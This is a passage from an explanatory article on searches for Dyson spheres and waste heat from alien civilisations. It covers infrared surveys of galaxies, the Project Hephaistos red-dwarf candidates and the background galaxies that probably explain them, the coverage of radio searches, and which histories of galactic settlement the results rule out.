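In 2016, Brian Lacki looked for the opposite extreme, a galaxy completely enclosed by material only slightly warmer than the background radiation of space. Curtis and colleagues report that he found none in a catalogue from the Planck space telescope, which would have shown a galaxy like ours enclosed in this way out to about 2.3 billion light-years.

| Search | Galaxies | Share of starlight collected | Result |
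|---|---|---|---|
| Zackrisson and colleagues (2015) | 1,359 discs | 75–90% | At most 3% of discs, tentatively 0.3% |
| Griffith and colleagues (2015) | About 100,000 | Over 85% | None |
| Lacki (2016) | About 3 million | All, at very low temperatures | None |
| Huang and colleagues (2026) | 19,617 | Over 21% of a Milky Way's light, at 300 kelvin | At most 0.016% of galaxies |
| Curtis and colleagues (2026) | 129 | 25%, at 300 kelvin | At most 2.6% of galaxies |

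Curtis and colleagues plan to extend their method to about ten million galaxies. Most of these have measurements at fewer wavelengths. In their tests, using fewer wavelengths raised the detectable level to 15–20% for ellipticals and 25–30% for spirals.

### Enclosed stars in the Milky Way

Surveys of individual stars can find a civilisation that has enclosed only a few stars. Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura found no nearly complete Dyson spheres among 545 stars within about 80 light-years. In 2009 Richard Carrigan examined 11,000 infrared sources recorded by an earlier satellite. The best candidates were mostly dusty stars, and the smoothest spectrum probably came from a distant red giant.

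The largest recent search is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues combined WISE data with measurements of about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. They looked for normal, mature stars that were too bright at 12 and 22 micrometres, and found seven, all red dwarfs. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, added three similar stars and found nothing unusual about any of the ten apart from the extra infrared light. Dust from colliding planets was a possible explanation, but astronomers had never seen so much around mature red dwarfs.

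Distant galaxies behind the stars now explain several cases. At 12 micrometres, WISE blurs together anything within about six arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked whether the infrared light was centred on each star and looked for faint neighbours in older images. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, whereas a Dyson sphere would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across.

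| Candidate | Distance (light-years) | Best-fit temperature (kelvin) | Share of starlight collected | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 138 | 8% | Nearby radio source suggests a galaxy |
| B | 690 | 275 | 7% | Background source likely |
| C | 720 | 187 | 14% | Background source likely |
| D | 690 | 178 | 16% | Background galaxy |
| E | 900 | 180 | 8% | Background galaxy |
| F | 860 | 176 | 17% | No clear sign of a background source |
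| G | 820 | 100 | 13% | Background galaxy with an active nucleus |
| H | 880 | 130 | 10% | Marginal evidence of a background source |
| I | 550 | 99 | 15% | No clear sign of a background source |
| J | 940 | 114 | 6% | Marginal evidence of a background source |

Candidates F and I are still unexplained, but this is only weak evidence of anything unusual. Ren and colleagues found no clear sign of a background source for D and E either, and Webb images later showed one behind each.

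Suazo and colleagues expected background galaxies to affect only a minority of the candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy close enough to confuse WISE, and applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars at those wavelengths only because there was a galaxy behind them, so the estimate should start from all five million stars. That gives about 60 cases. This is too high, because the search would have rejected many of these galaxies for other reasons, but it shows that chance alignments could account for all the candidates.

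*An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) describes a newer case, a star whose strong infrared light appears in every usable WISE exposure. WISE can't separate the star from a possible hidden source behind it, so this case also needs sharper images.

Project Hephaistos could find only partial Dyson spheres, because it started from a catalogue of visible stars, which would not include a completely enclosed one. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) calculates that the Webb telescope could detect complete spheres around red dwarfs and white dwarfs out to about 330 light-years. The spheres should have smooth spectra, without the features that dust grains produce. But Webb sees only a tiny part of the sky at a time, so astronomers would first need to know where to point it.

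### How much radio searches have covered

Radio telescopes could detect civilisations that use far less power, if they transmit. In 2018, Jason Wright and others published a calculation comparing the fraction of possible signals that radio searches had covered to a small pool's share of the Earth's oceans. The oceans hold about 1.3 × 10²¹ litres, so a pool of 10,000 litres is less than one part in 10¹⁷.

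The fraction is so small because signals can differ in many ways, including direction, distance, frequency, strength and how often they repeat. A search that covered a tenth of the range in each of these five would cover only one combination in 100,000. A small search can still rule out very common signals, though not rare ones, just as a pool of seawater is enough to rule out anything that should turn up in every litre of the ocean but too little to rule out dolphins.

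Later counts have shown that past searches covered more stars than first counted, because a radio telescope also picks up whatever lies behind its target. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2020 study that counted every catalogued star in the fields of Breakthrough Listen, a large radio search programme, and raised the programme's total from 1,327 stars to 288,315. A similar count in 2023 found 143,024 galaxies in 469 of the fields.

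In the earlier example where one star in 400 has a settlement, about 720 of those 288,315 stars would have one. Finding no signal from any of them is some evidence against settlements that transmit powerfully and all the time. This evidence is limited because more distant transmitters have to be stronger for us to detect them, and each observation is short.

*Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) uses existing radio surveys to limit how many galaxies could contain extremely powerful transmitters. At most about one moderately large galaxy in a million has technology whose radio output matches the light of an entire galaxy. At the highest frequency considered, 250 gigahertz, the limit is weaker, at one large galaxy in 2,000. For the combined output of many transmitters, the limits become weak or disappear below a Kardashev level of about 2.5, or 10³¹ watts, because most galaxies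 naturally emit that much radio power.

### The case for searching the galactic centre

In the 2021 simulation of a rotating galaxy, settlement spread fastest near the centre and stalled in the sparse outer regions, so the centre is a natural place to search. Centauri Dreams adds that astronomers already have other reasons to observe our galaxy's centre, such as its giant black hole. A single telescope field there also contains very many stars.

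The balance between new and dying settlements strengthens the argument. Suppose settlements last 500,000 years and the launch time near the Sun is a million years. Every expansion here would then die out. If stars are packed ten times as densely closer to the centre, passing stars come within range ten times as often and the launch time falls to about 100,000 years. The plateau there would be 1 − 100,000/500,000, or 80%. The inner Galaxy could therefore be mostly settled while our region stayed empty.

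One reader of Centauri Dreams objected that supernovae and close encounters between stars might make planets near the galactic centre uninhabitable. Another replied that a civilisation able to live in space might want planets mainly for their raw materials. Distance is a more definite problem, because the centre is about 26,000 light-years away and a transmitter there would appear nearly 70,000 times fainter than the same one at 100 light-years. Searching the centre is therefore a good way to look for powerful beacons, but a poor way to look for broadcasts like ours.

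In other galaxies, waste heat is hardest to recognise at the centre. Curtis and colleagues tested this on M77, a spiral with a dusty active nucleus. When they allowed for Dyson spheres, the model attributed 18% of the galaxy's starlight to them, even though astronomers already know the nucleus is there. Excluding the centre cut this to 10%, with a large uncertainty. Curtis and colleagues therefore recommend searching the outskirts of galaxies with little star formation. Settlement models predict fewer settlements there, but we could be more confident in a detection.

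### Which histories the results rule out

Griffith and colleagues saw their survey as a test of Hart's argument, which implies that most galaxies should be either empty or fully settled. The surveys have found no fully settled galaxies whose civilisations collect much of the starlight. Either very few galaxies ever produce a civilisation that spreads so far, or such civilisations use much less energy, but we can't tell which from the infrared data.

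Searches for waste heat limit how long a phase of high energy use could last. Huang and colleagues could have detected waste heat equal to 21% of the Milky Way's light in about 18,600 galaxies. Suppose settlers reach this level once in each galaxy's ten-billion-year history, at a random time. The table shows the chance that none of the 18,600 galaxies would be in this phase when we looked.

| Length of the phase | If it happens in every galaxy | If it happens in one galaxy in 1,000 |
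|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | Effectively zero | 16% |
| 100 million years | Effectively zero | 83% |
| 10 million years | 1 in 120 million | 98% |
| 1 million years | 16% | Over 99% |
| 100,000 years | 83% | Over 99% |

The surveys therefore rule out the possibility that most galaxies spend ten million years or more in such a phase. They barely constrain phases shorter than a million years, even if every galaxy has one. If the phase is permanent, at most about one galaxy in 6,000 can have reached it so far.

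That is still compatible with Olson's expanding civilisations. Half of the galaxies in Huang and colleagues' sample are within about 280 million light-years, and Olson expects the nearest visible expanding civilisation to be at least 250 million light-years away in nearly all plausible cases, and much farther in many. Olson also expects to see whole clusters of settled galaxies more often than single ones, so a survey of scattered nearby galaxies is not the best test.

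The survey of stars is much more informative than the galaxy surveys about a thinly settled galaxy. If one system in 400 had a settlement, and each settlement collected a tenth of its star's light, together they would collect 0.025% of the galaxy's light, too little for any of the galaxy surveys to detect. But about 12,500 of the five million stars in Project Hephaistos would have settlements, and the search should have found more than 100 of them even if it had missed 99%. It found seven candidates, most of which probably have galaxies behind them. It is therefore very unlikely that the Milky Way has this many settlements, each using that much energy.

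Searches have hardly tested for settlements that use as much energy as we do. If every system in a galaxy like ours had one, their total use would be 10²⁴ watts, as in the earlier example. Curtis and colleagues' method would need roughly two trillion times as much. They imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, who uses the same method on the Sun's neighbourhood. The astronomer could be confident of detecting us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years. The lack of waste heat is therefore no evidence against settlements like ours, and the radio searches are evidence only against those that transmit.

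The infrared surveys hardly test for extinct civilisations either. If settlers had enclosed every star in a galaxy with collectors for a billion years and then died out, and the collectors had broken up long ago, the galaxy would have appeared empty in every survey in the table of galaxy searches.
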